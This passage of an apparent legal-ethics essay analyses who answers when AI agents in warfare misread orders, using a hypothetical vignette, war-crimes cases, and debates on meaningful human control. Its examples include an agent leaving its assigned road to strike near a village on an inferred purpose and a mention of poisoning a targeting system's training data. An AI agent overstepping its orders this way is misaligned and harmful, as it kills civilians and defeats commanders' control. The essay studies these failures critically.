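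Oimann and Salatino also cite the philosophers Frank Hindriks and Herman Veluwenkamp, who question whether there is any shortfall in blame. A shortfall appears only if the blame for a machine's act has to equal the blame a human would have deserved for the same act, and they see no good reason to assume that. They seem right about blame, since there is no fixed amount of it that somebody must bear. But the lieutenant could also have told the villagers what he was thinking when he chose to strike, and the commander cannot give them that account however much responsibility he accepts.

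### Reading the order back

Armies already have subordinates read an order back in their own words. If an AI agent did the same, the commander would hear its interpretation and could correct or accept it. If the agent on the north road had told him that it interpreted his purpose as delaying reinforcements and might strike the village track, he could have forbidden the strike in a few words. If he had not objected, he could hardly have claimed later that the idea was the agent's alone.

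A useful read-back must contain more than the order itself. An agent that repeats "stop enemy vehicles on the north road until 0600" shows only that it received the message. It should also state the purpose it has inferred, any action it might take that the order does not name, and what it will do if it loses contact. The rescue vehicle in the vignette confirmed its route and constraints, but the commander learned only on the day that it would take a longer detour without consulting her if the radio failed. The vignette does not mention the vehicle telling her this beforehand.

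Spending a minute on this matters little for an order that runs all night, but much more when a target may disappear. An article on The Cove, an Australian Army website for professional discussion, describes a commander with 90 seconds to approve a strike recommended by an ally's AI system. Under the procedure it proposes, the operator announces the recommendation, the system's confidence, the model's identity and the source of its data, and the commander acknowledges each aloud before authorising anything. Because the human is repeating the machine's output, this procedure checks whether the commander has taken in the recommendation but leaves the machine's understanding of the commander untested.

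The same article suggests five questions for the legal officer, such as whether the target is lawful on evidence independent of the AI. In its example, the officer has 30 seconds to advise, or six seconds for each question and answer. The article also proposes that a second authority review riskier strikes, and that each unit set a limit on the delay this may cause. For urgent cases, it shortens the spoken exchange to a checklist that the commander signs. At that speed, the procedure may record the commander's consent without giving her much time to think, although the article reminds officers that they can always say no.

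The agent would also have to read the order back again whenever its understanding changed, and the commander would have to be awake and in contact.

### Limits on the agent's discretion

Limits are meant to constrain the agent when nobody is monitoring it. Oktenli would enforce them with a separate mechanism that the agent cannot alter or override with its own reasoning, because an enemy who deceives the agent could also lead it to conclude that an act is permitted. Before a high-stakes act, the system would pause for a set period and abort if no authorisation arrived. The agent would have more freedom when the stakes were lower. It might move a drone or collect more sensor data on its own, but a human would have to approve a strike near protected civilian buildings.

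Such a mechanism would probably have saved the villagers. Whatever purpose the agent inferred, the strike would have waited for the commander, and if he had approved it, the decision would have been his. With the right threshold, the mechanism could also have stopped the literal agent from destroying the trucks. The limits restore the commander's responsibility by removing the machine's discretion to interpret orders where that discretion could do the most harm. The agent still infers intent elsewhere, but it must follow the limits literally.

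Someone still has to define the limits, and the definitions raise the same problems as "enemy vehicle" did. A mechanism that protects civilian buildings needs their locations. Oktenli also warns that a check on each step can miss a harmful sequence of steps. Only the last of the agent's sub-goals on the north road would trigger the pause.

Pausing for permission delays the system, which loses any opportunity that passes while it waits. An enemy who jams the radio can keep it from acting at all. Doing nothing can also kill. Oktenli reserves his pause for high-stakes acts, but a vehicle that stopped whenever it could not get permission would leave the wounded soldier at the fallen tree. The rescue vehicle followed the opposite rule and had more freedom to act when it lost contact. That rule may suit a vehicle carrying a casualty, but it would be alarming in a drone carrying missiles. Whoever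 chooses between the two rules is making a decision about other people's lives and should be ready to explain it.

### What a log can prove

Keeping logs takes almost no time during an operation, but reading them afterwards takes work. Nichols wants units to record the model version, the mission orders, the tasks that agents gave one another and every human intervention. The article on The Cove also proposes recording the system's confidence, the evidence people used to check it and any doubts about its training data, and passing the records up for review so that doctrine can improve.

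These records restore some of the knowledge that an inquiry loses when a machine interprets an order. Filler thinks they could even make AI easier to examine than people, whose decisions under stress have always been hard to reconstruct. But he distinguishes traceability, the ability to reconstruct how a system reached its output, from accountability, which requires a human to answer for the consequences. A log provides evidence for holding a commander to account, but people still have to do that.

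A log is also better evidence of what happened than of what a commander should have known. The rescue vehicle's log could show when the first message failed, when the vehicle left the track and when the approval arrived. If a child had died at the farm, an inquiry could use those times to establish that the commander had not yet heard of the detour. To decide whether she should have known that the vehicle might continue without her, the inquiry would have to examine her training and the vehicle's certification, and question her and the people who approved its failsafe mode.

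## What criminal law says about a misread order

An inquiry can criticise a commander for not learning how her machine behaves, but a criminal court usually needs proof that she intended the harm or knew enough to expect it, because it can send her to prison. That makes it hard to convict her for someone else's interpretation of her order. Two American courts-martial faced a version of this problem in 1971, after a massacre in Vietnam.

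### Two trials over one order

On 15 March 1968, Captain Ernest Medina briefed his company for an attack on the village of My Lai the next morning. He told his men to expect an enemy battalion and said the civilians would have left for market by then. The soldiers met almost no resistance but killed several hundred villagers, most of them women, children and old men.

Lieutenant William Calley, who led one of the platoons, testified that Medina had ordered them to kill everyone in the village. Medina denied it and said that when a soldier asked whether the order included women and children, he answered no and told them to use common sense. Some men who attended the briefing remembered it as Calley did, and others as Medina did.

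The panel at Calley's court-martial could convict him without deciding what Medina had ordered. The judge told its members that an order to kill unresisting captives would have been illegal. Obeying such an order could excuse Calley only if he did not know it was illegal and a person of ordinary sense would not have known either. The panel convicted him of murdering at least 22 people. The panel at Medina's trial later that year acquitted him. It could hold him responsible for his men's killings only if it found that he actually knew during the attack that they were killing civilians and wrongfully failed to stop them.

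Neither verdict established what the order had meant. Medina was acquitted, but Calley was held responsible for acting on his own understanding of it. On the north road, an AI agent is in Calley's position. Coco (2026), in *Modes of Liability for AI-Enabled Crimes in International Criminal Law*, agrees with most scholars that an AI system cannot be criminally responsible, because it cannot form a guilty intention and punishment would mean nothing to it. The commander can still say that he never meant the village to be hit, and no one else can be tried for reading his order that way.

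He would have more trouble with Medina's appeal to common sense. Spadaro (2023), in *A Weapon is No Subordinate*, points out that military training assumes soldiers have common sense and basic morality, which autonomous weapons lack.

### What a court would have to prove

A prosecutor must first identify a crime. Enemy army trucks are normally lawful targets, and a track that reinforcements could use may be one too, so civilian deaths alone do not make either strike a war crime. Two crimes in the Rome Statute, the 1998 treaty that created the International Criminal Court (ICC), come closest, and both depend on what somebody intended or knew. One is intentionally directing an attack against civilians. The other is launching an attack knowing that it will cause civilian harm clearly excessive compared with the expected military advantage.

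Article 30 of the Statute sets intent and knowledge as the usual standard. The accused must have meant to cause the consequence or been aware that it "will occur in the ordinary course of events". The ICC's judges have taken this to mean virtual certainty. Zamani, in *Algorithms, Automation and Accountability*, sees Article 30 as a deeper obstacle than the opacity of the machines, because it does not cover people who foresee a possible harm and accept the risk.

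Other courts have convicted people on a lower standard of fault. The First Additional Protocol to the Geneva Conventions, agreed in 1977, makes it a grave breach to attack civilians wilfully. Coco explains that the Red Cross commentary on the Protocol counts reckless conduct as wilful, where being reckless means accepting that a result is possible without being certain of it. The UN tribunal for the former Yugoslavia adopted the same reading, under which ordinary negligence is still not enough.

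The evidence about the passengers on the north road would concern what the commander knew about the traffic. A patrol report that the enemy was moving families on army trucks might be enough to prove recklessness. Proving virtual certainty would require much more, such as a report that every truck that night would be full of civilians.

For the residents, the evidence would concern what the commander knew about the agent. He could not have learned from a patrol report that it would leave the road, only from training, the agent's read-back or watching it in exercises. Commanders are therefore harder to convict if their army tells them little about how their agents interpret orders.

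National military law gives prosecutors more options. Under American military law, involuntary manslaughter, one of the charges against Medina, does not require intent to kill, and neglect of duty is itself an offence. A commander who sent an agent over a populated area without learning what it might do could face charges like these even if no international court could try him.

### Ordering a crime

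Ordering looks like the natural charge against an order-giver. Case Matrix Network's *Ordering*, part of an online guide to international criminal law, breaks it into five elements:

1. Someone other than the accused committed or attempted a crime.
2. The accused gave an express or implied order to a subordinate or another person under his authority.
3. That person acted in execution or furtherance of the order.
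4. The accused intended to order the crime, or was aware of a substantial likelihood that it would follow.
5. The accused was aware that the crime was committed in execution or furtherance of his order.

Orders can be implied, so the second element seems to suit an agent that infers intent. An order to stop enemy vehicles on a road might well imply that their bypass should be closed too. But the commander must have conveyed that implication. If a recipient could create an implied order just by inferring one, Calley's belief about the briefing would have been enough to make Medina guilty.

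The fourth element comes from the 2004 appeal of Tihomir Blaškić, a Bosnian Croat general. The judges required the person giving the order to be aware of a "substantial likelihood" that a crime would be committed, and held that anyone who gives an order with that awareness has accepted the crime. Awareness of some risk was not enough, because a commander in war can nearly always foresee that a subordinate might commit a crime. Case Matrix Network uses this wording in its list for the Rome Statute, although Article 30 may require the ICC to apply a stricter test.

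The Strugar case shows that even an obvious risk can fall below the Blaškić standard. In December 1991 Pavle Strugar, a Yugoslav general, ordered an attack on Srđ, the hill above Dubrovnik. His artillery then shelled the city itself, deliberately and extensively. The trial judges found this "a marked step further" than his order implied. Strugar knew that his forces had ignored orders and shelled the city before, so the risk was real and obvious to him. The judges still held that it was not the substantial likelihood the standard requires, and they did not convict him of ordering the shelling.

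If several earlier episodes were not enough for Strugar, one or two odd decisions in exercises would probably not be enough for the commander on the north road. Under both designs, the charge would already fail at the first element, because no other person committed a crime. A human operator who launched the drones on the commander's behalf would count as another person, but the prosecutor would have to prove that the operator, who may have known even less than the commander, committed a crime.

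### The agent as a weapon

Article 25 of the Rome Statute allows the ICC to convict someone who commits a crime individually, jointly with others or through another person. The last category covers people who use someone else as a tool. For example, a man who gives a nurse poison labelled as medicine commits the murder through her, even though she is innocent. Article 25 applies whether or not the other person is criminally responsible.

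The legal scholar Paola Gaeta, in a proposal Zamani summarises, would treat autonomous weapons as unwitting intermediaries, like the nurse. The person who used the weapon would be liable if he had enough control over the circumstances and foresaw the likely outcome. Coco objects that an AI system, unlike the nurse, is an instrument and not a person, so he would charge its user with committing the crime directly, as if the user had pulled a trigger. Coco admits that the distinction has little practical effect, since the user is a perpetrator either way.

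This resembles the instrument argument for literal execution, but it also applies to an agent that guesses at its commander's purpose, because such an agent is still a weapon in Coco's sense. Suppose the commander wanted the village hit, knew that the agent treated every side road as a bypass, and left his order vague so that he could blame the machine. If a prosecutor could prove all that, he would be a perpetrator, and the agent's inference would give him no defence.

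Most commanders who give vague orders have no such plan, so the mental element is again the difficulty. Coco imagines a general who knows that an autonomous weapon has mistaken civilians for combatants before. Under pressure for results, he dismisses the warnings and lets it operate alone, and it destroys a school. Coco thinks a court that accepts recklessness as sufficient could convict the general as a perpetrator. The closest equivalent on the north road is a commander who had seen his agent strike inhabited places in exercises and sent it out unchanged. If he had only seen it leave its assigned road, he would have known of a different and smaller danger.

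A commander can also commit a crime by doing nothing. According to Coco, this could apply to someone who realises that an AI system is acting unlawfully, has a duty to stop it and deliberately lets it continue. If the commander had watched the drones turn towards the village and kept quiet, he could be convicted for his silence even though he could not be convicted for his order. A prosecutor could also use a read-back that mentioned the village to show what he knew before he sent the agent out. But if the read-back said only that the agent might attack the track, it would not show that he was virtually certain of the strike.

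The easiest person to convict might be an enemy who deliberately deceived the system. In another of Coco's scenarios, a cyber specialist corrupts the training data of an enemy targeting system so that it will mistake hospitals and refugee shelters for military targets. He wants civilians to die and the enemy to lose international support. If a court accepted that corrupting the data was an "attack", he would be a direct perpetrator. The same reasoning could apply to an enemy officer who broadcast false reports of tanks in the village to get its residents killed, and he would have the intent that the commander lacked.

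Some scholars hope to avoid the problem of intent through joint criminal enterprise, a doctrine the Yugoslav tribunal developed. Its widest form makes people who share a criminal plan liable for foreseeable crimes outside that plan. The strike on the track was outside the plan and perhaps foreseeable, but closing a road to enemy vehicles is not a criminal plan. Coco adds that the act outside the plan must itself be a crime, which is doubtful if a machine alone carried it out. The ICC has never applied this form of the doctrine, and Scharf and Bazzy note that the tribunal for the Khmer Rouge in Cambodia rejected it.

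### Can an agent be a subordinate?

The judges still convicted Strugar as a superior, because he had failed to stop the shelling or punish the men who did it. Article 28 of the Rome Statute makes a military commander liable for crimes by forces under his effective control if he knew or should have known about them and failed to take all necessary and reasonable measures to prevent or repress them, or to report them for investigation. "Should have known" is a much lower standard than virtual certainty. If Article 28 applied to AI agents, a prosecutor would not have to prove that the commander expected the agent to read the order as it did.

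Buchan and Tsagourias (2020), in *Autonomous Cyber Weapons and Command Responsibility*, argue that command responsibility can apply to autonomous cyber weapons. They compare these weapons to soldiers, who also make their own decisions within a system of command. A commander can give such a weapon orders, supervise it, change its instructions, withdraw it and replace it. ICC judges have treated similar powers over troops as signs of effective control.

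A soldier who ignores orders may be outside his commander's effective control. But Buchan and Tsagourias say that a weapon that does something other than what its commander ordered has not disobeyed him. It has executed the order differently because it processed the information differently, so it remains under his command. Only a "rogue" weapon, which pursues its own goal outside the framework of command, is entirely outside his control.

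The strike on the village track is hard to place in this scheme. The agent was trying to serve the commander, which suggests a misreading. But if he wanted the road clear for his convoy, the agent itself supplied the goal of delaying reinforcements. A court would have to decide how far an inferred purpose can depart from the real one before the agent counts as rogue, and the commander might then not be liable for the worst misreadings.

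Spadaro rejects the comparison with soldiers. She argues that commanders decide where and when to use every weapon they have, and this doesn't make the weapons subordinates. Other signs of effective control, such as the power to promote and discipline, make sense only for people. A commander also has a duty to punish crimes or pass them to the authorities, and cannot do either with a machine. Since effective control means the practical ability to carry out these duties, she concludes that no relationship of superior and subordinate exists. Buchan and Tsagourias interpret the duty to repress crimes more broadly, so that a commander can fulfil it by having the weapon reprogrammed or taking it out of service.

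Buchan and Tsagourias also disagree with Spadaro about whether a machine's act can count as the crime a commander is liable for failing to stop. Buchan and Tsagourias think the wrongful act is enough. If a mentally ill soldier kills civilians, he may not be guilty, but his commander can be liable for failing to stop him. Spadaro replies that excuses like the soldier's are exceptional, while a machine can never form a guilty intention. In her view, the subordinate has to commit, or be about to commit, a crime with all its elements.

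This disagreement stems from an older one about what superiors are guilty of. Some judges of the Yugoslav tribunal held that a commander answers only for his own neglect of duty. Buchan and Tsagourias prefer this view and use it to support their claim that the wrongful act is enough. But Article 28 makes commanders responsible for their subordinates' crimes, so Spadaro's reading fits its wording better. She also reasonably worries that stretching the rule would unfairly convict people for negligence merely because they were nominally in control.

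Under Spadaro's argument, a commander could still be liable if operators keep using an agent after it malfunctions. The first malfunction may not be a war crime by anyone, but it puts both the operator and the commander on notice. If the commander learned what had happened in the village and let an operator send out the same agent the next night, the operator might now have the knowledge that a war crime requires. The commander could then be liable as the superior of a human operator. To avoid that, Spadaro says, the commander might have to withdraw the system until engineers had fixed it.

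### Digital subordinates and digital co-perpetrators

Scharf and Bazzy want judges to adapt the existing rules. They propose treating AI systems as "digital subordinates" that commanders would have to test, monitor and override when necessary. The duty to discipline would apply to the people behind the system. Scharf and Bazzy would also count developers, procurement officers and operators as commanders, each with authority over a different part of the system.

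Lavender is an Israeli system that marks people in Gaza as suspected militants. According to reports, up to a tenth of its identifications were wrong, and analysts often spent only about 20 seconds on each target, mainly checking that the person was male. A commander who set that pace should have known that analysts would miss wrong identifications.

Lavender, however, recommends targets to humans, who then approve them. Scharf and Bazzy expect prosecutors to find a person to blame because, they stress, such systems do not decide autonomously. But nobody approved the strike on the village track. The proposal would help there only if the commander should have known that his agent might leave the road, and it does not specify how much technical understanding a court could expect of him. Coco sees the same uncertainty in Article 28 itself.

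Their other proposal, the "digital co-perpetrator", would make people accessories if they knowingly contributed to an AI system that was likely to cause unlawful harm. It relies on the case of Germain Katanga, a Congolese rebel whom the ICC convicted in 2014 over an attack on the village of Bogoro. He had supplied weapons and support to the attackers. Scharf and Bazzy take the judgment as a sign that the court will convict people for knowing contributions with foreseeable results. Zamani, however, reads it as confirming that the court will not extend liability to people who merely accept a risk.

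The two readings concern different parts of the case. Katanga could be convicted without taking part in the killing, but the human attackers who carried it out intended it. The judges convicted him under a provision that covers contributions to "a group of persons" acting with a common purpose, and Coco doubts that it can easily extend to a highly autonomous system. A digital co-perpetrator would have to take the place of those attackers without having a criminal purpose of its own.

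### The people who wrote the software

If an agent's interpretation came from its designers, a prosecutor might look at them instead. In *Are Programmers in or out of Control?*, Bo examines whether programmers could themselves be perpetrators. She begins with a self-driving Uber test car that killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018. Prosecutors dropped their investigation into Uber in March 2019. Federal investigators later found failings by both the company and the safety driver, but prosecutors charged only the driver.

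Bo asks whether the programmer could understand and foresee the risk of a death, and whether preventing it was part of the programmer's job. She does not think it is enough that the death would not have happened without the programmer's work, since that is true of many people's work. Under this test, programmers may be responsible for a badly designed algorithm but not for an enemy's unforeseeable new tactics or a jammed radio. They are more likely to be responsible if they adjust a weapon's targeting just before or during an operation, because they may then be able to foresee a particular attack.

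If an engineer defined "stop" as "destroy" in a literal agent's dictionary, and the software cannot tell who is inside a truck, he could foresee that the agent would eventually destroy trucks with civilians in them. Whether he committed a war crime still depends on what he knew and accepted. He would be at serious risk of conviction if he hid test results showing that the software labelled ambulances as army trucks, but not if he made an honest mistake, because negligence is generally insufficient for war crimes.

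A court would probably find it much harder to convict the people who trained the language model in an intent-inferring agent. They may have influenced how the agent interpreted "stop", but they did not foresee this order or this village, and may not have known that anyone would connect the model to a weapon. The integrator, who connected them, is a more plausible defendant if tests had shown the agent attacking places outside its orders.

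Timing is a further obstacle to holding programmers responsible for war crimes. These crimes must take place in the context of an armed conflict and be associated with it, but programmers may finish their work years before a war starts. Bo suggests that programmers' control could be said to continue for as long as their decisions shape what the weapon does. Buchan and Tsagourias would treat some outside programmers as commanders themselves, but only in very exceptional circumstances.

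### When nobody is guilty

A state can break the law of war even if none of its soldiers has committed a crime. Those who plan an attack must take feasible precautions to spare civilians, including in their choice of weapons. Spadaro notes that breaching this duty is not a crime under international law but can make the state responsible. As evidence of a breach, the families from the north road could cite a commander's decision to send out an agent that followed orders literally for the night with no check on who was in the trucks, and the villagers could cite an army's decision to let an agent choose new targets near their homes.

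State responsibility depends much less on who interpreted the order. Under the First Additional Protocol, a state is responsible for all acts by members of its armed forces, whether the fault lay with the commander, the officers who approved the agent or the staff who wrote its instructions. It may have to pay compensation, but only if there was a violation. If everyone took reasonable precautions and the agent failed in a way nobody could have expected, the state may owe the victims' families nothing. Even when it does owe them compensation, they usually depend on their own government to pursue the claim, because foreign states are generally immune from lawsuits over what their armed forces do in war.

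The American legal scholar Rebecca Crootof has proposed "war torts" to fill this gap. In 2016 she argued that autonomous weapons could seriously violate the law of war without anyone acting intentionally or recklessly, and that states should be strictly liable for such violations. She later extended the idea to civilian harm from lawful attacks. The villagers would then receive compensation whether or not anyone could have predicted how the agent would interpret the order.

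Some scholars would also apply strict liability to individuals. Coco describes a proposal to do this for "ultrahazardous" AI-enabled attacks, but calls it a significant departure from international criminal law. Imprisoning a careful commander for an unforeseeable strike would be very hard to justify. Making the commander's state pay is easier to defend, because the state chose to use the agent and can spread the cost. War torts are still only a proposal, and compensation would not give the villagers an explanation of the drone strike.

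The table below assumes, in the prosecution's favour, that the commander had read the patrol report about families on army trucks or had seen the agent leave its assigned road in exercises. Without such a warning, the commander could not be convicted of a war crime under either design.

| Route | Literal execution: the passengers | Intent inference: the residents |
|---|---|---|
| Ordering | Excluded: no other person committed a crime | Excluded for the same reason |
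| Direct perpetration, where recklessness is enough | Plausible | Doubtful: he knew the agent might leave the road, not that it might hit a village |
| Direct perpetration under Article 30 | Doubtful: the report would have to make civilian deaths virtually certain | Excluded, unless he wanted or knowingly allowed the strike |
| Perpetration through another person | Doubtful: the agent is not a person, and Article 30 still applies | Excluded, with the same exception |
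| Superior responsibility for the agent | Doubtful: possible for Buchan and Tsagourias, excluded for Spadaro | Doubtful for the same reason, and harder if the agent counts as rogue |
| Accessory to a "digital co-perpetrator" | Doubtful: courts would have to adopt Scharf and Bazzy's proposal | Doubtful for the same reason |
| Manslaughter or neglect of duty under national military law | Plausible | Plausible |
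| Programmers' liability | Doubtful: plausible only if an engineer knew of a dangerous flaw and accepted it | Doubtful for the integrator, excluded for the model's developer |
| State responsibility | No conviction; the state may owe compensation if it neglected precautions | The same |
| War torts (proposed) | No conviction; the state would pay without proof of fault | The same |

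## How each design fares under meaningful human control

Criminal law deals with a strike after it has happened, but campaigners for meaningful human control want governments to ensure beforehand that people have enough control over a weapon to answer for what it does. The British organisation Article 36 brought the phrase into the debate on autonomous weapons in 2013. The phrase spread quickly, partly because people could agree on it without agreeing on what humans have to control. Some want humans to control each use of force or its effects. Others think it is enough that the machine responds to the right human reasons, or that a commander controls the mission.

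In *On the purpose of meaningful human control of AI* (2023), Davidovic argued that people must say why they want human control before they can choose the right kind. She identified five common purposes and showed that they call for different institutions. Someone who only wants fewer wrong targets might remove the human if tests showed that the machine made fewer mistakes alone. That would not work for someone who wants a person to answer for each death, because even with a low error rate, the villagers' families would not know whom to ask. Stop Killer Robots' *Statement on Box V* (2026) ties control to accountability, which it considers possible only where there is meaningful human control.

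### Controlling each strike, or its effects

The strictest reading of "meaningful human control" requires a human to directly control everything the weapon does. Miller, in *Command Responsibility* (2021), expects some states to adopt it. Both designs fail under this reading, because nobody approved the strike on the trucks or the strike on the village track. The Patriot system in automatic mode also fails.

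The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), the guardian of the law of war, asks for less. During the last week of UN expert talks, recorded in the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), its delegate said that humans have to control a weapon's effects in the circumstances of a particular attack, but that the law does not necessarily require direct control over the weapon itself. In the delegate's account, states first rule out the systems that are hardest to control, and then restrict the rest by type of target, area, duration and number of strikes. Users must also be able to switch the weapon off.

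According to Article 36's *A36 comments on 26 July rolling text* (2024), the difficulty is that the user of an autonomous weapon does not choose or even know the specific target, or exactly when and where the weapon will use force, because it strikes whatever matches a general description, called a target profile. The commander on the north road is in this position under both designs. But if the agent executes his order literally, he at least knows that it will attack vehicles on that road before six o'clock. If it infers his intent, he may also be wrong about the kind of target and the place.

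One of the ICRC's proposals would have permitted the strike on the trucks but forbidden the strike on the track. Its *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) asks states to let autonomous weapons attack only objects that are military "by nature", such as tanks, warships and military radars. Other objects become lawful targets only through their use, purpose or location, and can stop being so before the weapon arrives. For example, a civilian bus may carry soldiers in the morning and schoolchildren in the afternoon. Army trucks are probably military by nature, but a village track could be a target only because of who might drive along it. Diplomats had removed the restriction from the draft, and the ICRC wanted them to restore it.

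The passengers show the limits of this approach. The ICRC claims only that such targets are much less likely to turn out to be civilian, and the trucks on the north road were the exception. A literal agent kept to the right type of target, area and hours, but the commander still did not know the effect on civilians, because he had sent the order hours earlier and nobody had checked the traffic since. A limit on the number of strikes might have helped. If the agent had been required to stop and report after destroying one truck, the commander could have learned about the passengers before it attacked the rest of the column.

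The result is less obvious for the ability to intervene than for the other limits. Either agent can have an off switch, but it helps only if the commander notices that something is wrong. A commander can see the problem on a map when drones leave the road for a village, but when they destroy enemy trucks on the road they were sent to watch, the mission looks like a success.

These limits allow an agent to infer intent, but the operational accounts rule out any agent whose inferences can change the limits themselves. An integrator could have fitted the drones with a separate lock that blocked weapon release anywhere except on the road, and left the agent free to work out the order's purpose within that area. The agent could then have spared the passengers but could not have struck the track.

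### Tracking the commander's reasons

In *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (2018), the philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven set out to explain why control matters for responsibility. They started from John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza's theory of free will, which holds that people have the control they need to be responsible for an action if it comes from a process that responds to reasons and is their own. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven adapted these two requirements into conditions for machines, and held that a system must meet both.

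The first condition, *tracking*, requires the system to respond to the relevant moral reasons of the people who design and deploy it and to the relevant facts in its surroundings. A machine can meet this condition far from its operator, without a radio link or manual control, provided that it would behave differently if those reasons or facts were different.

We can therefore test the agents on the north road by changing one fact in the story and seeing whether their behaviour changes. Suppose first that the trucks were carrying soldiers instead of refugees. The literal agent fails this test because it would have destroyed the trucks either way. Who was in them mattered most to the law and very probably to the commander, but the agent could have taken this into account only if someone had written an exception for civilians. The intent-inferring agent passes because it held its fire on account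 of the refugees and would presumably have attacked a column of soldiers.

The commander may want to delay reinforcements, or he may want the road empty for his own convoy. His order is the same in both cases, and the agent cannot open the file that mentions the convoy, so it strikes the village track either way. If he wanted to delay reinforcements, the agent guessed correctly, but its behaviour still did not depend on what he wanted.

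The agent also failed to respond to the people living beside the track, who were as strong a reason to hold fire as the passengers were. Intent inference can therefore do better than literal execution on tracking, because it lets a machine respond to reasons that nobody wrote down, though the machine may also infer a reason that nobody had and act on it.

It is also uncertain whose reasons the machine should track. In a 2020 article on cars that can switch between manual and automated driving, Giulio Mecacci and Santoni de Sio ordered reasons by how close they are to the machine's behaviour, from a driver's intention to turn the wheel, through longer plans such as getting home, to the norms of a whole society. A literal agent responds to the closest reason, the instruction the commander has just given. An agent that infers intent tries to respond to more distant reasons, which leave more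 room for disagreement. The commander wants the road closed, his superior may want it open by dawn, and the law protects the villagers regardless of what either of them wants.

### Tracing the strike to someone who understood it

The second condition is *tracing*. It requires at least one person involved in designing or using the system to understand what it can do, what effects it may have, and that others may rightly hold them responsible for those effects. The idea comes from cases such as drunk driving. A very drunk driver may be unable to control the car at the moment of the crash, but people trace the crash to his decision to drink, which he made while sober.

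Literal execution does fairly well under meaningful human control if the army has trained the agent's commander. The commander can then know that the agent will destroy any army truck on the road, whoever is inside, and that he will have to answer for it. Literal execution does worse if the relevant knowledge is divided among several people. For example, the engineer may know that the software sometimes mistakes ambulances for trucks, while only the commander knows that ambulances use the road. Knowledge was divided in this way when a Patriot crew shot down a British Tornado jet.

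When an agent infers intent, knowledge is more likely to be divided in this way, and there is more to know. The developer understood how the company trained the model, the integrator understood its tools, and the commander understood the battle. Nobody understood that this order, together with a note about a single truck seen at 2300, could lead to a strike beside people's homes. Devitt holds that when an AI system creates its own sub-goals, a human would have to audit its steps and reasoning to vouch for it, and nobody did this on the north road.

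A defender of the agent could reply that tracing does not require anyone to foresee the exact strike. The commander might have known that the agent fills in missing purposes and sometimes acts on them away from the place an order names. If that general knowledge is enough, the strike can be traced to him, much as Himmelreich makes commanders answerable for a risk. But then almost any weapon would pass the tracing test, as long as its user knew it was unpredictable. If someone must foresee each effect in detail, no agent flexible enough to be useful could pass. A reasonable standard between these two would require someone to understand the *kinds* of harm the agent could do. A commander who knew only that the agent "uses initiative" would not meet this standard, but one who had seen it attack places its orders did not mention probably would.

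The tracking and tracing conditions therefore tend to conflict. An agent tracks reasons well if it can respond to situations that nobody listed beforehand, but that ability also makes it harder for anyone to predict what it will do. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven did not draw this conclusion. They wrote before language-model agents existed and did not compare machines that execute orders literally with machines that infer intent. Mecacci and Santoni de Sio's work on driving supports the claim about tracking, since they explain how a machine can respond to reasons more distant than its user's latest command. The claim about tracing follows from applying that condition to an agent that supplies its own purpose. In later work, Santoni de Sio and Mecacci recommend designing systems to fit both human reasons and human capacities, which suggests that they see the two goals as compatible.

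They can be made compatible to some extent. An agent that uses inferred intent only to hold its fire would respond to the refugees, and its commander would still understand where it might attack. He would have to accept that it might sometimes let real reinforcements through, which could cost lives on his own side, but he could easily understand this kind of failure in advance. A read-back that named the track would also help by giving the commander, before the drones took off, the understanding he lacked.

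### Control in the targeting process

The legal scholar Merel Ekelhof has studied how armed forces already control violence, and argues that the debate pays too much attention to the last person to act before a strike. A pilot who drops a satellite-guided bomb on a set of coordinates may never see the target or know much about it. By then, intelligence officers have studied the target, lawyers have reviewed it, specialists have chosen the weapon, and a commander has approved the attack. Ekelhof argues that humans exercise control through this whole process. Miller concludes from her work that abstract ideas about supervision have little value unless they fit how military operations work.

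In NATO's doctrine, the process begins with the commander's intent, objectives and guidance. Staff then develop targets and compare the available weapons. The commander decides, the force plans and carries out the mission, and staff assess the results. To apply Ekelhof's account to the north road, an investigator would ask which of these steps people carried out for each target.

In the truck example, whether humans were in control depends on how the one-line order was prepared. A staff might have studied the traffic on the road for a week and concluded that only the army used it at night. The literal agent would then have carried out the last step of a process that humans controlled. Or the commander might have typed the order in ten seconds. The agent would have behaved the same way in both cases, so on this account a literal design is not enough to show that humans were in control.

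In the village case, no human carried out any of the steps. The agent supplied the objective, found the target, chose the weapon and attacked, all within a few minutes. The same inference would be much less troubling at the planning stage. If an agent had suggested at noon that the track was a possible bypass, a targeting officer could have looked it up and found the houses. Under a process-based account, a machine's interpretation of an order is objectionable when it comes so late that no human step remains before the strike.

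Treating control as spread across many people is realistic, but it is less helpful for establishing who answers for a death. If forty people each controlled part of the process, an inquiry may find that all forty did their part properly and that the mistake came from how the parts combined.

### Control through command

Miller, a US Army lawyer, makes the commander answerable. He defines meaningful human control as the control a commander needs to exercise responsible command. Commanders do not control every pull of a trigger, but they are still legally expected to control operations and prevent violations. In his view, designers must therefore build autonomous weapons so that commanders can understand what the weapon can and cannot do and explain this to their forces, limit at least when and where it operates, and investigate why it did something unexpected.

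His main example resembles the north road case. A commander has an autonomous weapon that hunts enemy tanks, which often travel on major roads near towns. Tests show that it mistakes other objects for tanks slightly more often than a human would. She could confine it to stretches of road far from any town, use it when there is little civilian traffic, and set up roadblocks to keep civilians out. If she wanted to use it closer to the towns, she might add no-fire areas, such as hospitals and crowded districts. If she could not trust it to tell tanks from civilian vehicles there, it would need more direct supervision.

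By this standard, literal execution gives the commander on the north road the control he needs, and most of the fault lies in how he used it. He chose the place and the time. He could also have put a roadblock at the edge of the nearest town, which might have stopped the refugees before they reached the drones, or at least given him warning that they were coming.

An agent that infers intent is more likely to fail the second requirement. If it can leave the road because it thinks the commander would want it to, his limit on where it operates is only a suggestion. Miller thinks a supervised weapon should let the commander decide beforehand whether it carries on or stops attacking if it loses contact. That works only if the agent treats "stop" as final, whatever it believes he intends.

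The third requirement is even harder to meet. Miller considers it essential that investigators can find out why an AI system made an unforeseen decision. If they cannot, he thinks commanders will probably have to restrict the weapon severely or stop using it. A language-model agent's explanation may not match what led to the strike. Investigators could check it by giving the agent the same order and records many times, with and without the 2300 note, and comparing how often it attacked the track in each case.

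Miller replies to the worry about unforeseeable acts much as Spadaro does, by arguing that the excuse works only once. That is convincing for a faulty guidance system, which will probably go wrong again in the same way, but misread orders are more varied. An agent that wrongly closes a village track one week may wrongly spare a bridge the next, and correcting the first mistake may not prevent the second. Miller's reply works only if commanders treat the agent's general tendency to supply missing purposes as the known fault. An army that deliberately fields such agents, or that accepts the wider delegation of meaningful human command, would have trouble calling that tendency a fault.

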